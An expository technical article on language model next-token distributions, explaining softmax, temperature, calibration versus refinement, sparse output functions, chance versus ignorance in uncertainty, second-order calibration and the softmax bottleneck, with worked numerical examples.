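# Language model outputs as probability distributions: what the constraints on the output imply for calibration

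## Language models as functions that return probability distributions

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each possible next piece. Chatbots and coding assistants write by drawing the next piece at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and calling the function again. People also use the probabilities to judge how much to trust a model's answers. If a model gives answer B to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.8, we can safely conclude that B has an 80% chance of being right only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Statisticians developed this idea for weather forecasts decades before anyone applied it to language models.

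### From a context to a point in the simplex

A piece of text is called a *token*, and each model has a fixed list of tokens, its *vocabulary*, of size $V$. Tokens can be single characters, parts of words or whole words. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) notes that the modeller chooses which to use. Most current models use parts of words. One token in the vocabulary represents no text and marks the end of the text. The tokens that the model has received so far are the *context*.

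A neural network first turns the context into a *hidden state* $h$, a list of $d$ numbers. (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, put $d$ between 10 and 10,000 for most language work.) The model also stores a vector $w_i$ of the same length for each token $i$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's *logit*, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, a score that is high when the token suits the context. Logits can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. The last step, the *softmax*, turns them into probabilities:

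$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, a positive number that is 1 by default. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms sum to 1.

A list of $V$ non-negative numbers that add to one is a point in the *probability simplex*, written $\Delta^{V-1}$. (The exponent is $V-1$ because the last probability follows from the others.) If $\mathcal{V}^*$ stands for the set of all finite token sequences, including the empty one, then the whole model is a function

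$$f : \mathcal{V}^* \to \Delta^{V-1}$$

and its value for a given context is the *next-token distribution*. With three tokens the simplex is a triangle:

```
              sun (1, 0, 0)
                    /\
                   /  \
                  /    \
                 / A    \
                /        \
               /          \
              /     B      \
             /              \
            /________________\
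   rain (0, 1, 0)         snow (0, 0, 1)
```

Each corner puts all the probability on one token. Point A is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is nearest to the sun corner and closer to rain than to snow. Point B, the centre, gives each token one third. Every possible forecast over the three tokens, good or bad, is a point in the triangle.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens (the three weather words and the end marker) and the context "Tomorrow:" produces the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all four exponentials, 11.475, which gives the column for temperature 1. The last two columns show the same calculation after dividing the logits by 2 and by 0.5.

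| Token | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability, $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | 0.455 | 0.865 |
| rain | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | 0.276 | 0.117 |
| snow | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.016 |
| end marker | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.002 |

This example shows some general properties, several of which Lee-Jenkins (2025) derives in *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction*. Adding 100 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because the factor $e^{100}$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.72 times as probable. No probability reaches zero, however low the logit. Raising the temperature moves each probability towards one quarter, and a temperature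 close to zero puts nearly all the probability on sun. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens.

Besides the softmax, Cotterell and colleagues describe the *sparsemax*, which picks the point of the simplex nearest to the list of logits. For the logits in the table, that point is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the sparsemax gives sun a probability of 1, while the softmax gives it 0.644. Both outputs are valid probability distributions, which shows that validity is a weak requirement.

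### The probability of a whole text

Next-token distributions combine by the chain rule of probability. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1 \dots y_n$,

$$P(y_1 \dots y_n) = p(y_1)\; p(y_2 \mid y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid y_1 \dots y_{n-1})\; p(\text{end} \mid y_1 \dots y_n).$$

The final factor, the probability of the end marker, separates a complete text from longer texts that begin with it. In the example, "sun" has probability 0.644 as the next token. If the model then gives the end marker a probability of 0.9, the complete text "sun" has probability 0.644 × 0.9, or about 0.58, and the remaining 0.064 goes to longer texts that begin with "sun". Without an end marker, the probabilities of all one-token texts would sum to one, those of all two-token texts would also sum to one, and so on for every length, so the sum over all texts would be infinite.

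The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that people often therefore take the $n$-th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens, before comparing texts of different lengths. In this example, the root is 0.9. These roots do not in general add to one over all texts, so they are scores rather than probabilities.

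Once the end marker is in place, the probabilities of all finite texts usually sum to one, but the softmax alone does not ensure this. In the strict definition that Cotterell and colleagues use, a language model *is* a probability distribution over finite texts. Any such distribution can be broken down into next-token distributions, but next-token distributions do not always combine into a distribution over finite texts. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two letters, a and b. As long as the text contains only a's, the next token is an a with probability 0.7, a b with probability 0.2 and the end marker with probability 0.1. After a b, only more b's can follow. Every finite text with positive probability is therefore a run of a's, and the probabilities of these texts add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one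 third. The other two thirds of the probability belongs to texts that never end.

Requiring a positive chance of stopping at every step does not guarantee that the probabilities of all finite texts sum to 1. In a second example from Du and colleagues, the chance of stopping at step $t$, counting from zero, is $1/(e^t+1)$. This is always positive, but it falls so fast that the probabilities sum to only about 0.702.

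Let $s_t$ be the chance that the text ends at step $t$, given that it has not ended before. The chance that it never ends is the product of all the terms $(1 - s_t)$. This product is zero, and the probabilities of finite texts add to one, exactly when some $s_t$ equals 1 or the sum $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + \dots$ is infinite. A stopping chance of $1/(t+1)$ meets this condition even though it approaches zero, because $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$ grows without limit. Du and colleagues proved that transformers (the network design behind most current language models) also meet it if they have a fixed number of layers. Such a transformer's hidden states stay inside a bounded region however long the context becomes, so the logit of the end marker can fall only so far below the others, and the chance of stopping stays above a fixed positive number. These models therefore define a valid probability distribution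 over whole texts as well as over single tokens.

### Log loss

Training scores the model's distribution against the token that came next, usually with *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For the temperature 1 distribution above, using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.44 if the next token is sun, 1.44 if it is rain and 3.44 if the text ends. The loss would be infinite if the model gave the next token probability zero, which is one reason to use softmax, since it never returns zero. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the loss for a whole text is the sum of the losses for its tokens, including the end marker.

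Log loss is also called *cross-entropy*, which is the name for its average. If texts come from a distribution $q$ and the model's distribution is $p$, the average loss is $-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)$. This is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, which is one reason to expect that training with log loss might favour calibration.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains the difference between predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 in terms of how often the predicted events occur. Of 100 events with prediction 0.6, roughly 60 should occur, and of 100 events with prediction 0.9, roughly 90 should. A single event, which either happens or does not, cannot show whether either prediction was good.

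For a model that chooses among several answers, the usual definition looks only at the top choice. The model's *confidence* is the probability it gives to its most likely answer, out of some stated set of answers. *Confidence calibration* then requires, for every value $c$ that the confidence takes,

$$\Pr(\text{the top answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

When the possible answers are the tokens in the vocabulary, the "right" one is the token that came next; when they are the four letters of a multiple-choice question, it is the correct letter. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write the calibration condition in an equivalent form and stress that it depends on the collection of cases, so a model might satisfy it on trivia questions and violate it on arithmetic. Stricter definitions check the whole distribution, not just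 its largest entry.

The temperature columns in the table show that a valid distribution can be miscalibrated. Suppose a test collection consists of many contexts that produce those same logits, and sun comes next in 64.4% of them. At temperature 1 the confidence is 0.644, so the model is calibrated on that collection. At temperature 2 the confidence is 0.455 and at temperature 0.5 it is 0.865, so the model is miscalibrated at both, even though its top token is still sun and its accuracy is unchanged.

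A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Foster and Hart (2022) illustrate this in *Calibeating* with weather that alternates, with rain on odd days and none on even days. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, since it rains on half of the days marked 50%, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who announces 75% on odd days and 25% on even days separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but is miscalibrated, because it rains on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days.

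Of the two flawed forecasters, the miscalibrated one has the better *Brier score* (the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better), with 1/16 against 1/4. It is also easier to correct, because anyone with a record of past days can relabel its 75% as 100% and its 25% as 0%. The constant forecast of 50% lacks *refinement*, which is how well predictions separate cases with different outcomes, so no relabelling can reveal which days are wet. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces the argument for refinement to DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid, writing around 1980.

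A language model that ignores its context and always returns the overall frequency of each token in ordinary text is a constant forecaster. It is calibrated on text of that kind, but it could not complete a sentence sensibly. Calibration is therefore a minimal requirement, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) puts it, but if a forecaster fails it, some bets that look favourable by the forecaster's own probabilities lose money. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a similar point about two models that are each right 90% of the time. If confidence tracks correctness in only one of them, the other gives its users no warning of the 10% of answers that are wrong.

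The softmax returns a valid distribution for every context and every setting of the model's weights, even if the weights are random and the network has never processed any text. This does not guarantee calibration, because no step in the computation compares the probabilities with what happens. Whether a probability of 0.8 means "right eight times in ten" depends on the model, its training and the cases on which people use it.

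### Base models and post-trained models

The answer may depend on how far the model has been trained, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of model. A *base model* has had only the first stage of training, in which developers adjust its weights to lower the log loss of the next token over a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or may continue with more questions if such a text would plausibly continue that way.

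*Post-training* turns a base model into one that follows instructions. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), it usually combines two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the model generates its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that people prefer. Some developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

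Models trained with log loss and models trained with a reward both end in the same softmax, so their outputs are equally valid as probability distributions. Log loss depends on the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, whereas a reward depends on the response the model produced. An ordinary reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model gave that answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

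## What a single probability distribution can and cannot say about confidence

For each context, a language model's softmax returns one list of positive numbers that sum to one, regardless of how developers trained the model. Each of these constraints limits what a user can learn from a probability of 0.8.

### Confidence relative to the alternatives

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a high probability shows only that a token fits the context better than the other tokens do. If all four weather logits were 100 lower, every token would fit the context very badly, but sun would still have a probability of 0.644.

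*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that log loss does not determine the overall level of the logits, so two models can have equal losses on every text and very different logits. Developers sometimes control the level anyway, because very large logits can make training unstable. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes two methods. The *z-loss* adds a penalty of $\lambda(\log Z)^2$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which pulls $Z$ towards 1. *Centring* subtracts the average token vector from every token vector after each training step, which keeps the average logit at zero in every context.

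The level does matter in models that transform the logits before the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) gives the example of *soft-capping*, which replaces each logit $z$ with $s\tanh(z/s)$ to keep it between $-s$ and $s$. With a cap of 30, adding 100 to the four weather logits before capping would push them all close to 30 and make the tokens almost equally probable.

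Some researchers treat the level as a sign of how familiar an input is. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared two photographs labelled by an image classifier with 100 classes. The classifier labelled the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second 27th. Its confidence was 1.0 for the first and 0.998 for the second, so the probabilities gave almost no sign of the error. The *negative free energy*, which at temperature 1 is $\log Z$, was 32.49 for the first and 14.08 for the second.

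This signal may not carry over to language models. The z-loss pushes $\log Z$ towards zero for easy and hard contexts alike, and centring the logits can change $\log Z$ without changing any probability. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, compared the largest logit with the largest probability on multiple-choice questions. The probability separated right answers from wrong ones better in 10 of the 12 models for which they had both.

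Because the $V$ probabilities sum to one, the largest cannot be below their average, so confidence is at least $1/V$. A confidence of 0.5 is therefore the minimum on a yes-or-no question but twice the minimum of 0.25 on a question with four options. Even the minimum is a definite forecast and can be miscalibrated. For example, a uniform distribution over four options is miscalibrated if one of them is right half the time.

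Because the probabilities must sum to 1, they also cannot express "none of these" unless one of the outcomes stands for it. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which has no good way to describe a picture that shows both. *Inhibited Softmax for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2018) adds an extra output whose logit is a constant. If that constant is 0, the extra output in the weather example gets 1/(1 + 11.475), or about 0.08. Lowering the four weather logits by 3 raises it to about 0.64, while sun stays 2.72 times as probable as rain. The extra logit stays fixed when the others shift, so their overall level now affects the probabilities. In the paper's tests on images unlike the training data, this method beat simple baselines and roughly matched ones that need more computation.

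A language model can produce the words "none of these" or "I don't know", but they share a fixed total probability with every other continuation. For a base model, their probability should reflect how often such words follow similar contexts in the training text. In a quiz book that prints an answer to every question, they would rarely follow even a hard question.

The probability left over after the answer letters may not measure doubt about the answer. Suppose the letters A to D receive 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and other tokens share the remaining 0.60. The 0.60 could mean that the model has no good answer, or only that many texts of this kind continue with something other than a letter. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) started from the first hypothesis but found that the total probability on the letters depended more on whether the model had understood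 the task. Dividing each letter's probability by that total, which turns 0.30 into 0.75 in this example, gave much better calibration.

### Probabilities that never reach zero

The softmax cannot return exactly 0 or 1 for finite logits, except through rounding. Lee-Jenkins derives the softmax as the distribution that maximises the average logit plus $T$ times the *entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is largest when the probabilities are equal. As *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains, the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. Moving a small enough amount of probability onto a token that has none therefore always increases this sum, however low the token's logit.

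*Canonical calibration* requires that, among all contexts for which a model predicts the same distribution, the frequency with which each token comes next equals its predicted probability. If a token never follows any of those contexts, its probability should be zero, so a softmax model fails because it gives every token a positive probability. Strictly impossible continuations are rare in ordinary writing, since people make typing errors and quote odd strings, but they are common in text that obeys fixed rules, such as a list of legal chess moves.

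The failure can be very small. If the text never ends after "Tomorrow:", the weather model is wrong to give the end marker a probability of 0.032, but lowering that token's logit from −1 to about −11.4 would cut the probability to one in a million. These small errors can still add up over a long text. If 100,000 impossible tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, the model will draw one of them in 1% of steps. Many systems therefore set low probabilities to zero after the softmax and rescale the rest. *Top-k sampling* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and *nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. In the triangle from the previous section, dropping snow moves the forecast onto the edge between sun and rain.

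Other output functions can assign zero probability by themselves. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced the sparsemax and a loss for training it. The sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every logit, replaces negative results with zero, and sets the threshold so that the results sum to one. At temperature 2 the weather logits become 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.25, and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The *entmax* family includes the softmax, the sparsemax, and functions between them such as 1.5-entmax.

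Translation shows why exact zeros can help. An empty translation consists of the end marker alone, so its probability is a single factor, whereas a real translation multiplies dozens of factors. If the end marker has a probability of 0.001 at the first step and a good 60-token translation averages 0.85 per token, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00006 and the empty one is more probable. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) measured how often models preferred the empty text to the translation that a search procedure had found:

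| Output function | German to English | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | 7.5% | 29.8% | 31.7% |
| 1.5-entmax | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| sparsemax | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |

In open-ended writing, *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) found that sampling from an entmax model produced less repetition than sampling from a softmax model, and that people rated the text as more coherent and engaging than text from top-k or nucleus sampling. But a model that can assign zero probability can do so for a token that does occur, which makes its log loss infinite. The paper therefore proposed a modified measure that first adds a small amount to every probability. Exact zeros make canonical calibration possible where the softmax rules it out, but they do not guarantee it. The softmax remains the standard choice for generating text.

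### Chance and ignorance

Suppose someone has tested a coin thoroughly and found it fair. A second coin may be biased, and every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. For a single flip, the right probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins. The uncertainty about the fair coin comes from chance and is called *aleatoric uncertainty*, which no further study will reduce. Part of the uncertainty about the second coin comes from not knowing its bias. This part is called *epistemic uncertainty*, and more flips would reduce it.

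The difference appears when we ask about two flips of the same coin. For the fair coin, two heads have probability 1/4. For the unknown coin, we average $\theta^2$ over all values of the chance of heads, $\theta$:

$$\int_0^1 \theta^2\, d\theta = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, so it raises the probability of a second. The contrast is sharper in a third case, where the coin has either heads on both sides or tails on both sides, with equal probability.

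| Coin | Heads | Two heads | Second head, given a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unknown bias, uniform prior | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A single distribution over heads and tails contains only the numbers in the first column. Ordinary calibration does not distinguish the coins either, because a forecaster who announces 0.5 for many coins of any one kind and flips each once will see heads about half the time.

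Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. For each of many X-rays, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a fracture that needs a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish them. If each scan has only one diagnosis, the records look the same in both cases. If two doctors judge each scan independently, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

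Although a single distribution cannot express this difference, a language model can in principle, because its next-token distribution changes with the context. For example, after "The first flip was heads. The second was", it can give heads a probability of 1/2 or 2/3.

### Training on two answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turned this observation into a training method. They collected two independent answers to each question and trained a model to predict the first from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. If the model gives the correct distribution of answers, seeing the first answer should not change its prediction for the second.

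Let $p_1(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ from the question alone, and $p_2(y \mid y)$ its probability when the model has just received $y$ as the first answer. The method then calculates

$$v(y) = p_1(y)\,\bigl[\,p_2(y \mid y) - p_1(y)\,\bigr].$$

For heads with the unknown coin, $v$ is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, the variance of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the fair coin it is zero. Johnson and colleagues proved that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $v(y)$ equals the squared gap between $p_1(y)$ and the true probability, averaged over inputs that the model does not distinguish. They call this property *second-order calibration*. It also gives confidence intervals. If $v$ is at most 0.0005 for a group of coins that the model gives a 0.5 chance of heads, at least 95% of them have a true chance of heads within 0.1 of 0.5.

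Their first test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people choosing each label. The error in estimating the squared gap was 0.009 for $v$ from their best model and 0.039 for the best rival method, a group of eight separately trained networks. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the centre of each picture and adding classes. The group's actual squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but the variance among its members stayed at 0.014. All eight networks failed in similar ways, so their agreement was a poor sign of knowledge. The pair method's error in estimating the squared gap rose only to 0.011.

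In the second test, a small transformer learned to make true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often in training. A sentence can have a low probability because the digit is unfamiliar or because a true answer can be phrased in many ways. The ratio $p_1(y)/p_2(y \mid y)$ largely removes the effect of phrasing. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.094 for a sentence spelling out "seven" and 0.53 for a sentence calling the digit even. These are close to one in ten and one in two, as we would expect if the model had no information about the digit.

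If the model is calibrated on pairs, the probability that the training process would never produce the statement is at most one minus the ratio. In the experiment, the share of false statements was generally slightly below this limit. Filtering by the ratio reduced the share of false statements about as well as, or better than, filtering by the probability of the sentence or by agreement among repeated samples. But some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few badly formed sentences had ratios of 10,000 or more. The limit depends on calibration over pairs of whole texts, which is hard to achieve.

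The method also worked in a simulated navigation task. Experts crossed a frozen lake while avoiding a dangerous patch, and the model's input included the patch's position in only half of the cases. When the position was missing, filtering by the ratio rejected routes across the lake and kept those around it.

### From pairs to mixtures

Ahdritz and colleagues extended the idea from pairs to any number of labels. Their *higher-order predictor* returns a mixture of distributions instead of a single distribution. For the fair coin, the mixture contains only the distribution with a 50% chance of heads. For the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, it contains the 100% and 0% distributions in equal parts. The predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all cases that receive the same mixture, the true distributions occur in the same proportions as in the mixture.

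The entropy of the average forecast splits into two parts. The average entropy of the distributions in the mixture measures chance, and the remainder measures ignorance. With natural logarithms, the total is 0.693 for every coin in the table. This is all chance for the fair coin, 0.5 chance and 0.193 ignorance for the coin of unknown bias, and all ignorance for the third coin. The entropy of any mixture can be split this way, but only higher-order calibration ensures that the part attributed to chance matches the true average amount of chance in the cases concerned.

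To test this, the researchers trained an ordinary image classifier on 45,000 pictures with one label each. They used half of CIFAR-10H to learn the mixtures and the other half to check them, grouping the pictures by predicted class and confidence. The estimates of chance became more accurate as the number of labels per picture grew, with a clear gain beyond two. The pictures with the highest share of ignorance mostly showed objects from unusual angles or in tight crops, but people recognised them easily. Those with the highest share of chance were mostly blurry or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

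This approach needs several independent labels for the same case, which do not always exist. A patient, for example, has only one outcome. The amount of data required also grows in proportion to the number of possible labels raised to the power of the number of labels per case. With two labels per case, ten classes give 100 combinations, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion. Johnson and colleagues avoided listing the combinations by having a transformer generate the two answers in sequence, but this led to the unreliable ratios in their text experiment.

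Later research studies simpler outputs. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026), the predictor returns only a mean and a variance, and calibration lets users read the variance as a measure of ignorance. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker check that needs only one outcome per case. It requires forecasts with the same mean but different variances to be calibrated separately. Suppose that, among forecasts with a mean of 0.5, events occur in 40% of the low-variance cases and 60% of the high-variance cases. The overall rate can still be 50%, but the check detects that each group is miscalibrated. The check does not show whether the variances themselves are correct.

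Another proposal requires less computation and estimates ignorance directly from the logits. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) uses the largest logits at each step as the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over points in the simplex. For two outcomes, parameters of 1 and 1 describe the coin of unknown bias, while 100 and 100 describe a coin that is almost certainly close to fair. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to models whose logits are private, using a second model that imitates their responses. It argues that the softmax removes the absolute amount of evidence. The softmax does remove the overall level of the logits, but log loss doesn't constrain that level, so it need not measure evidence.

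Developers can instead train a model to output a Dirichlet distribution, as *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) does with small language models. The model is then no longer restricted to a single probability distribution, but the added uncertainty estimate also needs testing. In the CIFAR-10H comparison by Johnson and colleagues, a Dirichlet-based method had the largest second-order error, 0.377.

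### Coherence and calibration

Probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the axioms of probability. Cotterell and colleagues state these axioms as rules about events: no event has a negative probability, the set of all outcomes has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. In the weather example at temperature 1, "sun or rain" must have probability 0.644 + 0.237, or 0.881. We can check coherence from the probabilities alone, but checking calibration also requires a record of what happened.

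Every temperature gives a coherent distribution, but across a set of contexts that all produce the weather logits, at most one temperature gives sun a probability that matches how often it comes next. If sun comes next in only 20% of those contexts, no temperature works, because the most likely of four tokens always has a probability of at least 0.25.

Changing the temperature may not calibrate a model that is overconfident in some contexts and underconfident in others. Suppose a model with a two-token vocabulary has confidence 0.9 in contexts where it is right 60% of the time, and 0.6 in contexts where it is right 90% of the time. No temperature calibrates this model, because changing the temperature raises or lowers both confidences together and never swaps their order. Choosing a temperature from data still often helps with real models.

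The softmax guarantees coherence only within one context. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 after "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.6 after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" Each distribution is valid, but exactly one of the two events will happen, so their probabilities should sum to 1, not 1.3. Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 70 pence for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and 60 pence for one that returns £1 if it stays dry, losing 30 pence whatever the weather.

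### Do softmax probabilities measure confidence?

Many researchers argue that softmax outputs are not probabilities. Akhavan Attar and colleagues reproduce a long list of such criticisms, including Tucker Kirven's remark that adding a softmax "does not magically turn outputs into probabilities". A softmax does turn outputs into probabilities if "probabilities" means coherent numbers. The remark makes sense as a warning about calibration or about ignorance, which most of the listed criticisms address.

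Two results support the critics. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) ran a digit classifier 100 times on each image, randomly switching off part of the network each time. For some images, the output for a digit could be high in one run and low in another, so a high probability from a single run could hide a lot of variation. Akhavan Attar and colleagues also showed that information from the logits can improve *prediction sets*, which are lists of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. When that probability was 99%, using the free energy, which is computed from the logits, cut the average list in one comparison from 25.79 classes to 22.90. At 90% it made almost no difference, with 3.16 classes against 3.17.

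Others hold that the probabilities are useful once someone has tested them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) examined how well confidence separates familiar images from images unlike the training data. It used *AUROC*, which here is the chance that a random familiar image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%. Softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99%, and methods designed for this task typically added only 1 to 5 points. These results suggest that the softmax contains some information about ignorance. Its formula does not guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but trained image classifiers often produce it.

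Plaut and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 chat models, the newest from 2024, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong was 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, and 51.8% for Falcon 7B, the least accurate, which is barely better than guessing. Across models, AUROC rose strongly with accuracy.

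Even a miscalibrated probability can help rank answers, and a test on past questions can show how often answers at each probability level are right. But the critics' strongest point is that even a probability that passes this test leaves out information some decisions need. A probability of 0.5 gives a fair price for a bet on one flip of a coin, whether the coin is known to be fair or its bias is unknown. Someone deciding whether to pay for a trial flip before betting needs to know which kind of coin it is, and the 0.5 does not contain that information.

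## Which distributions the output layer can produce

The softmax can return any distribution without zeros, since the logarithms of the desired probabilities can serve as the logits. But a language model cannot produce arbitrary logits, because it computes all $V$ of them from a hidden state of only $d$ numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, $d$ is 2,304 and $V$ is about 256,000. The resulting limit on the reachable distributions is called the *softmax bottleneck*.

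A small model shows the effect. Its hidden state is a single number $h$, and its token vectors are 1 for sun, 0 for rain and −1 for snow, so the logits are $h$, 0 and $-h$. As $h$ increases from very negative to very positive, the forecast moves along a curve in the triangle, from the snow corner through the centre to the sun corner. On this curve, the squared probability of rain always equals the probability of sun times the probability of snow. The earlier point A, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), is not on the curve, because 0.3 squared is 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.1 is 0.06. Other token vectors would give other curves, including one through A, but no single curve fills the triangle. With two hidden numbers, the model could reach every point inside the triangle.

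### The rank of the logits

The logits for $N$ contexts form a table with one row per context and one column per token. The table is the product of an $N \times d$ matrix of hidden states and a $d \times V$ matrix of token vectors, so its *rank* is at most $d$. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows, however many contexts there are.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, compared this table with the one a perfect model would need. Let $A$ be the table of the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities, all of which they assume to be positive. Adding a constant to a row of logits changes no probability, and such additions change the rank of the table by at most one. It follows that if

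$$d < \operatorname{rank}(A) - 1,$$

the model returns a wrong distribution in at least one context. A larger or cleverer network below the output layer does not help, because the network only chooses the hidden states.

The theorem matters only if the true table has high rank. Yang and colleagues conjectured that it does for natural language, but they could not prove this because nobody has access to the true distribution. One of their reasons was that small changes in context have specific effects. For example, "north" is often followed by "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They also doubted that a few hundred basic meanings could combine to produce all others. If they were right, the rank could be as high as the vocabulary size, around 100,000, while typical models of the time had a few hundred hidden numbers.

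Other evidence for the conjecture came from a different output layer, the *mixture of softmaxes*, which computes several softmax distributions from each context and returns their weighted average. Averaging after the softmax removes the limit on the rank. On a standard collection of news text, the mixture reduced *perplexity* (the exponential of the average log loss) from 57.3 to 54.4, a drop of about 0.05 in log loss per word, with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement fits the conjecture but may have another cause, because a mixture differs from a single softmax in more than its rank.

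The theorem also sets a very strict standard, under which a distribution is wrong if the ratio between any two probabilities is wrong, even if both tokens are almost impossible. A model that gives a token a probability of one in ten million instead of one in a billion fails, just like a model that gives the wrong token the highest probability.

### Tokens that can never rank first

A more serious failure would be a token that the model can never make more probable than every other token. In the model with one hidden number, rain is such a token. Its logit of 0 always lies between $h$ and $-h$, so its probability never exceeds one third, even in a context where the next token is always rain.

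Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, showed when this happens in general. Suppose a token's vector lies inside the *convex hull* of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The vector is then a weighted average of other token vectors, $w = \sum_i a_i w_i$, where the weights $a_i$ are positive and sum to one. For every hidden state,

$$w \cdot h = \sum_i a_i\,(w_i \cdot h),$$

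so the token's logit is a weighted average of other logits and cannot exceed the largest of them. Its probability can therefore never exceed one half. If the last word of a fixed phrase has such a vector, the model cannot be confident of that word however often it has met the phrase in training.

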